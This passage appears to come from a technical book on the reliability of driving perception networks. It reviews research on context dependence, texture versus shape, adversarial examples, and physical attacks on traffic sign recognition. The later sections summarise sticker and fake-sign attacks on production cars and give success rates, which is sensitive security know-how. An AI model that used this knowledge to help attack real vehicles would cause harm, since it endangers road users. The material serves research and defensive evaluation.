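Shetty and colleagues also tested a classifier that identifies which of 80 kinds of object an image contains. They required its score for an object, such as a keyboard, to be higher when any other object was removed from the image than when the object itself was removed. The classifier failed this test on one image, where its "keyboard" score was 1.99 with only the monitor removed and 4.67 with only the keyboard removed.

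The classifier broke this rule in 34% of cases on average across all classes, and in more than 90% of cases for computer mice. Yet its average precision for mice was 0.88, where 1 means that every image with a mouse ranks above every image without one. A mouse nearly always lies near a monitor in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that mainly recognises desks can score highly on mice.

The rule is strict because a single removal can break it. When Shetty and colleagues used the average over all removals instead of the worst one, the overall figure was 24%. Zebras, elephants and giraffes caused few violations. The violations mostly involved small or indistinct objects that usually appear beside a conspicuous one, such as a skateboard under a person. Small objects often appear beside conspicuous ones in traffic too.

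### Training on edited images

The obvious remedy is to train the network on images of streets without cars. Shetty and colleagues removed objects from images, kept the labels for everything that remained, and added the edited images to the training data. For the cow classifier, this would mean adding images of cows without grass, which would break the correlation between the two measurements.

The results depended heavily on which objects were removed. Removing objects at random lowered the mean IoU over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because it often removed beds, sofas and mountains, which leave holes too large to fill convincingly. Favouring small objects gave 0.379. The best version reached 0.385 by favouring classes the network already segmented well and penalising the network for still predicting the removed object in the filled area.

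With this version, no single removal affected road in more than 9% of cases or sidewalk in more than 14%. On the unedited images without cars, IoU rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for road and from 0.40 to 0.46 for sidewalk. These were the same 149 photographs as before, so their difficulty cannot explain the gain, which is further evidence that the network had relied on cars. On images with cars, sidewalk IoU fell from 0.67 to 0.65, so the sidewalk gap between images with and without cars shrank from 0.27 to 0.19. The remaining gap may be due to continued dependence on cars or to the images without cars being harder.

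Another experiment indicates that edited images can stand in for a combination of classes missing from the training data, but add little once real examples are available. It used only the classes car, road and sidewalk. When every training image contained at least two of them, UPerNet reached a mean IoU of 0.520 on images with a single class, and edited images raised this to 0.646. When the training data already included single-class images, editing raised the figure only from 0.670 to 0.675, and performance over all test images fell from 0.774 to 0.742.

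### Why context cannot be banned

At a focal length of 720 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 100 m away is about 12 pixels high. That is barely enough to distinguish a person from a post, so the surroundings are useful evidence. Suppose the pixels alone favour "person" over "post" by 2 to 1. At a crossing where people outnumber posts by 5 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for a person. On a motorway where posts outnumber people by 20 to 1, they are 10 to 1 for a post.

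Both answers are correct on average. A network that ignored the surroundings would make more mistakes in total, yet the one that uses them is most likely to miss the person who has climbed out of a broken-down car. (The calculation assumes that people and posts look the same in both places.)

Recent work still tries to add context to driving detectors. In *Context-Aware Feature-Fusion for Co-occurring Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026) combined the features of each candidate object with those of the other candidates in the scene. On BDD100K, a large set of driving images, average precision for small objects rose from 12.12% to 14.73%. On Cityscapes, a set of city street images, it fell from 12.03% to 11.19%, and overall precision fell from 36.44% to 35.47%. The benefit of context evidently varies between datasets, though differences of about one point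 may come from chance in training.

A network also takes in an object's surroundings, even if its designers don't want it to. Each value in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the image, and the box around an object always includes some background. *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018) shows a half-hidden cat that a detector labeled "zebra". Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. Also blanking the non-cat pixels inside the box changed it to "cat", and then adding random noise outside the box changed it to "dog".

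### Objects in the wrong place

In their best-known experiments, Rosenfeld and colleagues added objects to images instead of removing them. They cut an object, such as an elephant, out of one photograph and pasted it at many positions in another, such as a living room. At some positions the detector missed the elephant, and at one it reported a chair. Objects that the elephant did not touch, such as a cup, also disappeared from the output or changed class.

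They counted these side effects over 29 images. At 20.6% of positions, the boxes around the original objects no longer matched the earlier ones, by a fairly loose criterion. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered something, and the figure fell to 4.5% for positions where it covered nothing. The pasted object could therefore affect the detection of objects it didn't cover, but much less often than one would guess from the pictures. Rosenfeld and colleagues also concede that pasting creates abrupt edges unlike any in the training images.

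Detectors still have this dependence, although they have changed a great deal since 2018. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) placed objects from everyday photographs on new backgrounds and tested five detectors, including recent ones such as RF-DETR and YOLO26. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%. These increases are relative to a starting figure that may be small. For example, a detector that missed 5% of objects before would miss about 16% after a rise of 227%.

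For most of the missed objects, the detectors proposed no adequate box at all, rather than one with slightly too little confidence. On the fifth of backgrounds that fit the objects least, the share of objects for which a detector proposed any adequate box fell by 22.5% on average, while its confidence in the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

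Zlotnikov and colleagues graded how well an object o fits a scene type p by

NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o)·P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

where P(o, p) is the share of images that show the object in that scene, and P(o) and P(p) are the shares that show each of them at all. The value is 0 if object and scene meet only by chance, and approaches 1 if they always appear together. Pizza scores +0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

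They then applied the same scale to 36,335 objects in unedited photographs. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the fifth that fit their surroundings worst and, oddly, 8% to 23% more in the fifth that fit best. They suggest that the increase among the best-fitting objects arises because detectors learn narrow expectations of how an object looks in its usual place. It might also arise because typical scenes are crowded and objects hide one another. As with the road and sidewalk, the evidence that context matters depends on edited and unedited images giving similar results, which they clearly do for the worst-fitting objects.

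A detector need not depend strongly on context. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) reports a test of a seal detector on 660 composite images, which put 44 seals into 15 environments each. The detector missed the seal in only 42 images (6.4%), and almost never in offices and cities. The miss rate was highest on beaches, where one would expect a seal, at 31.8%, apparently because sand sometimes obscured the animal. A carmaker therefore has to measure context dependence in its own detector rather than infer it from another's.

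### Detectors on the street

The road seems to be the most important context for detecting vehicles. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) set the internal values of a detector trained on Cityscapes to zero wherever the image showed road. This harmed vehicle detection more than doing the same for sky, and the harm was greatest for small vehicles. Another detector found three of four vehicles in an image from a driving simulator, but only one after the researchers masked the road.

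The drop rate measures this effect as the number of detections that change when one kind of background is removed, divided by the number of objects present. In Cityscapes, detection of most kinds of object depended most on road. In Virtual KITTI, a set of computer-generated street scenes, the highest drop rate for cars was only 0.03, so the dependence varies greatly with the data.

Masking the road is a cruder intervention than removing a car, because every real street has a surface and the mask probably also removes the shadow under each vehicle, which MonoDepth relied on. Some of the loss may therefore come from the vehicle's missing lower edge rather than the missing road.

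Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, used an image generator to put unusual objects on the road in otherwise unchanged street scenes. They then tested detectors that search for whatever a short text describes. Across four sets of generated objects, the detectors tended to fail in the same scenes, whatever the object was. But the objects in each scene had always stood in the same spot, so Mütze and colleagues made 2,000 copies of selected scenes with an object at a random point on the road. They found regions where Grounding DINO, the best of the detectors, repeatedly overlooked objects. Such regions also appeared when every object was a robot.

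The blind regions changed with the scene, the detector and the wording of the text prompt. Grounding DINO missed 25 of 179 real objects on the road when prompted with "object" and 61 when prompted with "obstacle on the street". Generated objects may blend into some patches of asphalt better than others, so these maps do not prove that the surroundings caused the misses. But they do show that a detector's result for an object in one position is a poor guide to its result for the same object a few metres away.

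Training methods that aim to remove such dependence directly are still hard to judge. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with causal confusion in planning, where a driving model acts on a signal that is only correlated with the real reason to act, but part of the method concerns perception. The paper's example is that pedestrians and strollers often appear together, so a network may recognise a pedestrian by the stroller. A pedestrian without a stroller would then be harder to recognise.

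To counter this, Tang and colleagues sort the internal descriptions of objects from an already trained model into ten clusters, which they treat as typical contexts. For each new object, the network estimates how much the context has added to the score of each class and subtracts it:

corrected score = original score − λ · estimated context contribution

The model learns a separate λ for each class. The average precision of object detection rose from 27.37% to 30.46%, but that gain comes from the whole method, including the parts for prediction and planning. The strollers are an illustration, and Tang and colleagues report no test in which they removed one. They chose ten clusters because the dataset has ten classes of object, so a cluster may well represent pedestrians in general rather than the objects that appear with them. An object removal test could settle whether the correction does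 what its name implies.

### Combinations a test set leaves out

Engineers commonly sort the test images for an operational design domain by weather, time of day and type of road. A category such as "dry, daylight, residential street" then contains streets lined with parked cars and perhaps a few that the city has cleared of cars for road works. A cleared street looks easier to a person, so engineers are unlikely to list it as a triggering condition for ISO 21448. The overall score will not show the problem either. If 5% of the images showed streets without cars, and UPerNet's figures applied, the average sidewalk IoU would fall only from 0.67 to about 0.66.

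This weakens the safety case's claim that the test set covers the operational design domain. The test set may include every kind of object in every kind of weather and still never show objects that usually appear together apart from each other. Covering all combinations is impractical. Twenty classes form 190 pairs, and with four kinds of weather and three types of road there are 2,280 conditions, without counting groups of three.

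Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, argue that engineers should define unusual situations by what the training data lack rather than by what people find strange. One earlier scheme listed traffic jams as anomalies, although some automated cars on sale operate only in traffic jams. A known object in an unusual place is a problem only for a network whose output depends on location. Engineers therefore have to derive the list of difficult combinations from the training data and the particular network.

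Object removal is a practical way to draw up that list. It works on labelled images a carmaker already has, and it narrows the search to the few pairs of classes that show large effects. The team can then photograph real streets where one member of a pair is missing, and report the results separately instead of averaging them into the total. For UPerNet, sidewalks without cars would be near the top of the list.

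The method can detect that a network depends on an object only if someone has outlined the object and an inpainting network can plausibly erase it. It would miss a network that recognised sidewalks by the style of the houses behind them, because buildings are usually too large to remove.

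## Texture and shape in object recognition

Removing the objects around a pedestrian can show that a network depends on them, but not which properties of the pedestrian it uses. It could use shape, meaning her outline and the arrangement of her parts, or texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as fur, brick or leaves. People can recognise an elephant from a line drawing that shows no skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. This became one of the best-known claims about how networks see, and it contradicted many researchers' assumption that networks work by shape, combining edges into wheels and wheels into cars.

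### A cat with elephant skin

The experiment began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as car, bicycle, cat and bottle, and 48 images of textures, three per category. A technique called style transfer changed the fine patterns of each photograph to match those of a texture image, while leaving the contours roughly in place. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues used only photographs and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly before style transfer.

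Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The networks, which had learned from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, classified the same images. The result is the share of shape decisions:

shape share = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that matched the shape, and N_texture is the number that matched the texture. The shape share leaves out answers that matched neither. It was 95.9% for people, but 42.9% for the network AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

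The networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. Geirhos and colleagues did not rely on that result, because these images are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might explain the failures. The cue-conflict images are statistically closer to photographs.

Small patterns are enough to do well on ImageNet. A modified ResNet-50 that used only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, with no information about their arrangement, had the correct class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of images, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer predicted the label. When trained and tested on these images, the patch network reached 10.0% and the normal ResNet-50 79.0%. Training on them also raised the shape share of ResNet-50 from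 22% to 81%. Since the architecture was the same, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training images.

Training on both ordinary and repainted images also lowered ResNet-50's error score on a standard set of 15 image corruptions, including snow, frost and fog, from 76.7 to 69.3. An object detector built on a network trained on both kinds and then tuned on ordinary images reached an average precision of 75.1%, compared with 70.7% for one built on the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues attributed these improvements to the greater use of shape. However, the network trained only on repainted images, which had the 81% shape share, gave a detector with 70.6%, no better than the ordinary network. More varied training images could explain the improvements just as well.

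### Choosing between cues and losing one

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to the cue-conflict study. The textures transferred onto its images also carry colour and pieces of outline. They cover the background as well as the object, so the texture class occupies more of the image than the shape class. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows images from the study in which the shape or the texture is ambiguous.

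Their more basic objection is that a forced choice shows which cue has more influence, but not how much a network depends on either. Suppose a classifier gives 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape. For a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" gets 3 points and "cat" gets 2, so the classifier always answers "elephant" and its shape share is 0%. But if a filter removes the texture from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still gets 2 points and "elephant" gets none, so the classifier is right every time. A detector with the same scoring that reports an object only above 4 points would find the ordinary cat, which gets 5 points, but miss it if either cue were removed.

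Fog and dusk weaken the texture of a pedestrian's coat without replacing it with the texture of something else. Images with texture removed are therefore closer to what a car's camera usually records than images in which texture and shape conflict, although a van covered in a photograph of a forest would be a real case of conflict.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to also break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that largely kept edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grayscale. Twenty people labelled the images by choosing from written category names instead of icons.

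| Share of original accuracy kept in the tests by Burgert and colleagues | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

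Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training reduces this dependence considerably, and CLIP's results are close to those of humans.

The comparison between columns, 79.5% after smoothing and 27.6% after shuffling, is weaker than it looks because the two cues were not removed equally. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet, and these account for some of the drop, though clearly not all of it. When Burgert and colleagues drew only the lines of an 8 by 8 shuffle onto intact images, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 after real shuffling.

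Comparing rows avoids the problem of unequal strength, because people and networks were tested on the same images. Reducing texture lowered people's accuracy by about 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. That network therefore depended on texture more than people do, even if "bias" is too strong a word.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as texture. For manufactured objects, the 2018 texture images often showed many copies of the same object, such as rows of bottles. If a network answered "bottle", that counted as a texture decision, even though the pattern contained the outlines of bottles, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies mostly on small pieces of the image.

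Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025) show how much the results depend on the filter in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*. They removed texture with edge-enhancing diffusion, which spreads colour along edges but hardly across them until surfaces are nearly flat. To break up shape, they divided the image into 32 irregular cells and filled each with a random piece of the same image. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, kept 33% of its accuracy without texture and 86% with shapes broken up. This is nearly the reverse of the 79.5% and 27.6% above, even though the pieces were of similar size, roughly 40 pixels across. The networks, images and scoring rules also differed, but the stronger texture filter probably accounts for much of the contrast.

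Heinert and colleagues' ranking of 43 classifiers agreed closely with the ranking from the cue-conflict images (rank correlation 0.905). Researchers can apparently agree on which of two networks uses more shape even when they disagree about whether either is "biased towards texture".

### What street scenes teach a network

The photographs in these experiments mostly show one object each, and the results may not carry over to other images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on aerial and satellite photographs and found that it depended heavily on texture, while colour mattered most for medical images.

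In *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024) studied how much a network can learn about street scenes from each cue alone. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several altered versions of the Cityscapes training images. To isolate shape with colour, they applied a variant of edge-enhancing diffusion described in *Reducing Texture Bias of Deep Neural Networks via Edge Enhancing Diffusion* (2024). To isolate texture, they cut patches of classes such as road, building and car from the photographs, assembled them into mosaics, and filled random polygons with the mosaics, so that a region's outline no longer revealed its class. For colour, they used a network that processed each pixel separately.

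They then tested every network on Cityscapes photographs, removing colour for those trained without it. They used a convolutional network and a transformer, a newer design that relates distant parts of an image to one another more directly.

| Mean IoU on Cityscapes in the tests by Mütze and colleagues | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary images in grayscale | 0.64 | 0.64 |
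| Shape with colour | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Shape with brightness only | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Texture with colour | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Contours only | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Colour of single pixels | 0.11 | not tested |

Removing colour made almost no difference as long as shape and texture remained, much as with MonoDepth. But without texture, colour raised the convolutional network's score from 0.28 to 0.42. A cue that seems dispensable in a normal test may matter when another fails.

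The poor result for contours is misleading. When Mütze and colleagues also converted the test images into contour drawings, the convolutional network's IoU rose from 0.13 to 0.56. Contours evidently contain a great deal of information, but a network trained only on line drawings cannot extract it from photographs. Geirhos and colleagues had the same difficulty with silhouettes.

Results differed sharply between classes. Mütze and colleagues took an IoU of about 0.2 as a sign that a network had learned something useful about a class. The network trained on shape and colour reached that level for most of the 19 classes, while the one trained on texture and colour reached it mainly for classes that cover large areas, such as road, buildings and vegetation. Shape worked better for small objects, which matters for recognising pedestrians and distant vehicles. The colour of single pixels was enough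 to locate a car roughly.

Within four pixels of a border between classes, the shape network labelled 56.5% of pixels correctly and the texture network 37.2%. Farther from the borders, the figures were 88.6% and 75.1%. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a pedestrian half a metre wide and 50 m away is about 7 pixels wide, so practically all of the pedestrian's pixels are close to a border. The border figures are therefore the better guide to how accurately each network would label such a pedestrian, although they are averages over all classes.

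In the driving simulator CARLA, however, the texture network reached an IoU of 0.57, close to the shape network's 0.61, and was more accurate inside regions. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator's limited number of textures, which makes surfaces easy to tell apart. *Texture-Shape Bias Balancing for Robust Synthetic-to-Real Semantic Segmentation in Automotive NIR Imagery* (2026) found a matching pattern for near-infrared car cameras. For every architecture it tested, the network trained on real images relied more on shape than the one trained on synthetic images. Carmakers who add simulated scenes to cover rare situations may therefore also change which features the network learns.

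### Equal scores, different cues

Training on a single cue shows what a network can learn from it, but a network trained on ordinary images may make little use of that cue. Heinert and colleagues therefore also tested 23 segmentation networks that others had trained on ordinary images. On unaltered Cityscapes images, the convolutional network DeepLabV3+ had a mean IoU of 0.80 and the transformer SegFormer 0.82. Without texture, DeepLabV3+ fell to 0.18 and SegFormer to 0.39, a difference that testing on unaltered images alone would not reveal.

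Their summary measure divides each score by the average over the tested networks before comparing them:

shape bias = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t)

Q_S is the network's IoU on images with texture removed, Q_T is its IoU on images with shape broken up, and s and t are the averages of these scores. DeepLabV3+ scores 0.42 on the resulting measure and SegFormer scores 0.58, where anything above 0.5 counts as biased towards shape. Without the division by s and t, SegFormer's Q_S of 0.392 and Q_T of 0.400 would give 0.495, a slight bias towards texture. The measure ranks networks against one another, so whether a network counts as biased towards shape or texture can change with the other networks in the comparison.

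The texture-free score may be a useful indicator of robustness. Across the 23 networks, its rank correlation with robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions was 0.76, compared with 0.50 for the ordinary score. Transformers had higher texture-free scores and were also more robust, so some of the correlation may reflect the type of network rather than its use of shape.

Recent work has applied the repainting method to street scenes. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) repaints either the whole image or irregular cells within it in the styles of random paintings. In the near-infrared study, repainting a larger share of the image consistently raised the measured shape bias. But a higher shape bias does not by itself show that a system is safer, since the detector with an 81% shape share gained nothing from it.

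Training method, type of image and architecture all affect whether a convolutional network appears to rely on texture or local shape, so published results are a poor guide to the network in a particular car. A safety case from 2019 could have cited good evidence for texture and planned tests with unusual paintwork and clothing, while one from 2025 could cite equally good evidence for local shape and concentrate on partly hidden pedestrians instead. As with context, the team has to test its own network, here with several strengths of filter and separate results for pedestrians, and repeat the test after each retraining. This takes little time, since Burgert and colleagues needed between one and ten minutes to evaluate a network on a dataset.

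## Traffic signs and patterns people cannot see

People can see texture, outlines and parked cars, even if few would rely on them as a network does. Networks also respond to patterns too faint for anyone to notice. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, computed changes that make a network give a wrong answer while a person still sees the same object. For example, a network may call a photograph of a cat a deer after its pixels are changed too slightly for anyone to see. Random changes of the same size rarely do this.

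In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that many such errors come from real patterns in the images that help the network classify correctly but are invisible to people. Researchers had long tended to treat these errors as defects caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of inputs with thousands of dimensions.

### Features that are useful but not robust

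Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes too small to see:

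E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ = 0. Suppose one feature averages 0.8 in the first formula and permitted changes can shift it by at most 0.1. Its average stays at or above 0.7, so it is robust. Another feature averages 0.5, but permitted changes can shift it by as much as 2, perhaps because it adds up faint contributions from thousands of pixels. Its average can fall to −1.5, in which case it points to the wrong class.

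Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features by altering every training image imperceptibly so that an ordinary network assigned it to another class. They then relabelled the image with that class. In one version they picked the new class at random. In the other they gave every image from a given class the same wrong label, such as "deer" for every cat, so a person would see all the labels in this second set as wrong.

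They trained a new network on the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They did this for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and for a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Accuracy on ordinary test images in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Trained on altered images with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
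| Trained on altered images with a fixed wrong label per class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the network reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that had learned from what people see in its training pictures would label cats as deer and score close to zero. The network must therefore have learned to recognize cats in large part from faint patterns added to pictures of other things.

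Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite kind of training set, keeping mainly the features used by a network they had trained to resist such changes. Ordinary training on that set produced a network with good accuracy and considerable resistance, so the weakness depends partly on the data.

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that a change computed for one network also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by changes computed for the original network, as one would expect if they pick up the same faint patterns. Two different networks in one car may therefore share this weakness, just as the four depth networks all relied on the contact point.

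### Bugs as well as features

Several researchers repeated or varied the experiment within months. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made image changes that fooled one CIFAR-10 network at least 98.6% of the time but carried over to a newly trained network in only 0.8% to 1.7% of cases. The usual kind of change carried over in 52.1% to 82.5% of cases. When he trained a network on his altered images, with a fixed wrong label for each class, it classified only 2.5% to 2.8% of ordinary images correctly. It had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, and gave those labels ("deer" for a cat) in more than 70% of cases. These adversarial examples contained nothing useful about the new class, so they exploited defects of one network.

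Nakkiran also trained a network to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. When trained until it fitted even the wrong labels, the network misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01, but stopping the training early produced a robust network.

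Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the random-label version. The alterations can also slightly strengthen visible, robust features of the new class, and a simple classifier using only robust features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, which is the figure for the reduced ImageNet. The correct total is 63.3%, so the leak accounts for more than a third of the accuracy. In the fixed-label version, his classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, so leakage does not explain the 43.7% accuracy.

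In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) raises an objection about what the new network learns from. He took a half-trained network, kept only the 18,768 images that it had classified wrongly, and trained a new network on those wrong labels without altering any image. The new network still reached 49.7% accuracy on ordinary test images. Wallace concludes that wrong labels produced by a network pass on some of what that network has learned. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that this restates their own hypothesis, since only useful features could be passed on in this way. They also point out that Nakkiran's images had labels from a network too, but did not pass on what that network had learned.

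Engstrom and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Both sides therefore agree that some of these errors would disappear with better training, and that others would remain because the network is using something that helps it on the test set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) has since questioned whether the non-robust features are really useful.

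A newer account, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has internal dimensions. For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one by 1 then changes each of the others by −0.5. An attack can exploit many such small overlaps at once. In the small models studied, the overlap was about twice as large in ordinary networks as in networks trained to resist attack. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by finding, again in small models, that training against attacks makes the network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap.

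All this evidence comes from small pictures of single objects or from artificial models. It shows that networks can learn from patterns people cannot see, but not how much a network in a car depends on them.

### The altered stop sign

The best-known road example used changes that people could see but would probably ignore. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers were designed to look like ordinary graffiti, and a driver would still read the sign as "STOP".

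The researchers built two sign classifiers. One classified 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other, trained mainly on German signs, reached 95.7%. The researchers photographed the altered sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 m and angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it with a smartphone while driving towards it from about 76 m away at up to 32 km/h, and classified every tenth frame.

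The first classifier read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in all 15 photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames. The second read it as a speed limit of 80 in 12 of 15 photographs and 87.5% of frames. It had read the unaltered sign correctly, so the stickers caused the errors.

The conditions favoured the attack, however, because Eykholt and colleagues had full access to both classifiers and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With less exact cropping, the rate of the intended misreading fell to 70% for the first classifier and 60% for the second, although both still misread the sign in at least 90% of cases. A car first has to find the sign in the whole scene, and *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that ordinary detectors resisted such signs. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted their method to detectors. *Fooling a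 Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful attack on a commercial sign-recognition system in a real car.

### Published attacks on production cars

Most later attacks were still tested only on research networks. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three of them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, and reported the results in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (NDSS security symposium, 2025). The three attacks, RP2 (the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method), SIB and FTE, all aim to hide a sign from the system.

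The team did not have access to the cars' networks, so it computed each attack on two public networks and relied on the attack transferring to the cars. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs, and one of these cars recognised both. This gave 30 combinations of attack, public network, car and sign. The team tested each combination three times, driving at 8 km/h on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons.

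Only two of the 30 combinations worked, one using RP2 and the other SIB. Each succeeded in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would fail all three runs in about 6% of cases. They also had to rebuild the attacks from descriptions. They estimate that the results represent at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this treats one model as representative of every car of its brand. The low overall success rate is still good evidence that an attack's success on research networks poorly predicts its success on the road.

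One reason may be how the cars store signs. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign because they stored it until they passed its position, however long that took.

This memory makes hiding a sign harder and faking one easier. Suppose a sign is readable from a distance d, the car travels at speed v, and the system needs a time t to store a sign. The approach then contains m = d/(v·t) opportunities to store it. A hiding attack must work at every one of them, while a fake sign needs to succeed only once:

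hiding success = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

fake-sign success = 1 − (1 − g₁)·(1 − g₂)·…·(1 − g_m)

Here fᵢ and gᵢ are the success rates of the hiding attack and the fake sign at opportunity i. At 12 m/s, a car has five opportunities to store a sign that is readable from 30 m, if storing it takes half a second. An attack that hides the sign 80% of the time at each opportunity hides it for the whole approach in only 33% of cases, while a fake sign that succeeds 20% of the time at each opportunity appears on the display in 67% of cases.

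Wang and colleagues applied the hiding formula to measurements on six research networks:

| Hiding a stop sign, in the tests by Wang and colleagues | Transfer success in the original paper | Average success per frame on six research networks | Estimated success with memory | Combinations that worked in production cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 (both signs) |
| SIB | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 (both signs) |
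| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 (both signs) |

For SIB, which also has a version that fakes signs, the estimate for faking was 64.2%, about five times the figure for hiding.

The formulas treat the opportunities as independent, but an attack that works at 20 m is more likely to work at 15 m too. The formulas therefore probably understate how often hiding attacks succeed and overstate how often faking attacks do. Memory also cannot explain all the results. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that was fooled did remember stop signs. The fooled car's network may have been more vulnerable.

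Tests with fake signs fit the prediction. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports tests of two commercial systems using signs made with an image generator. When the memory was cleared before each run, the displays showed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of runs. The tests did not measure whether a car braked or accelerated.

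*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) studies attacks on traffic signs that use changes in near-infrared light, which cameras can register but people cannot see. The hardest case it tested was making a network read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, probably because the two signs look so different.

### Defences in 2026

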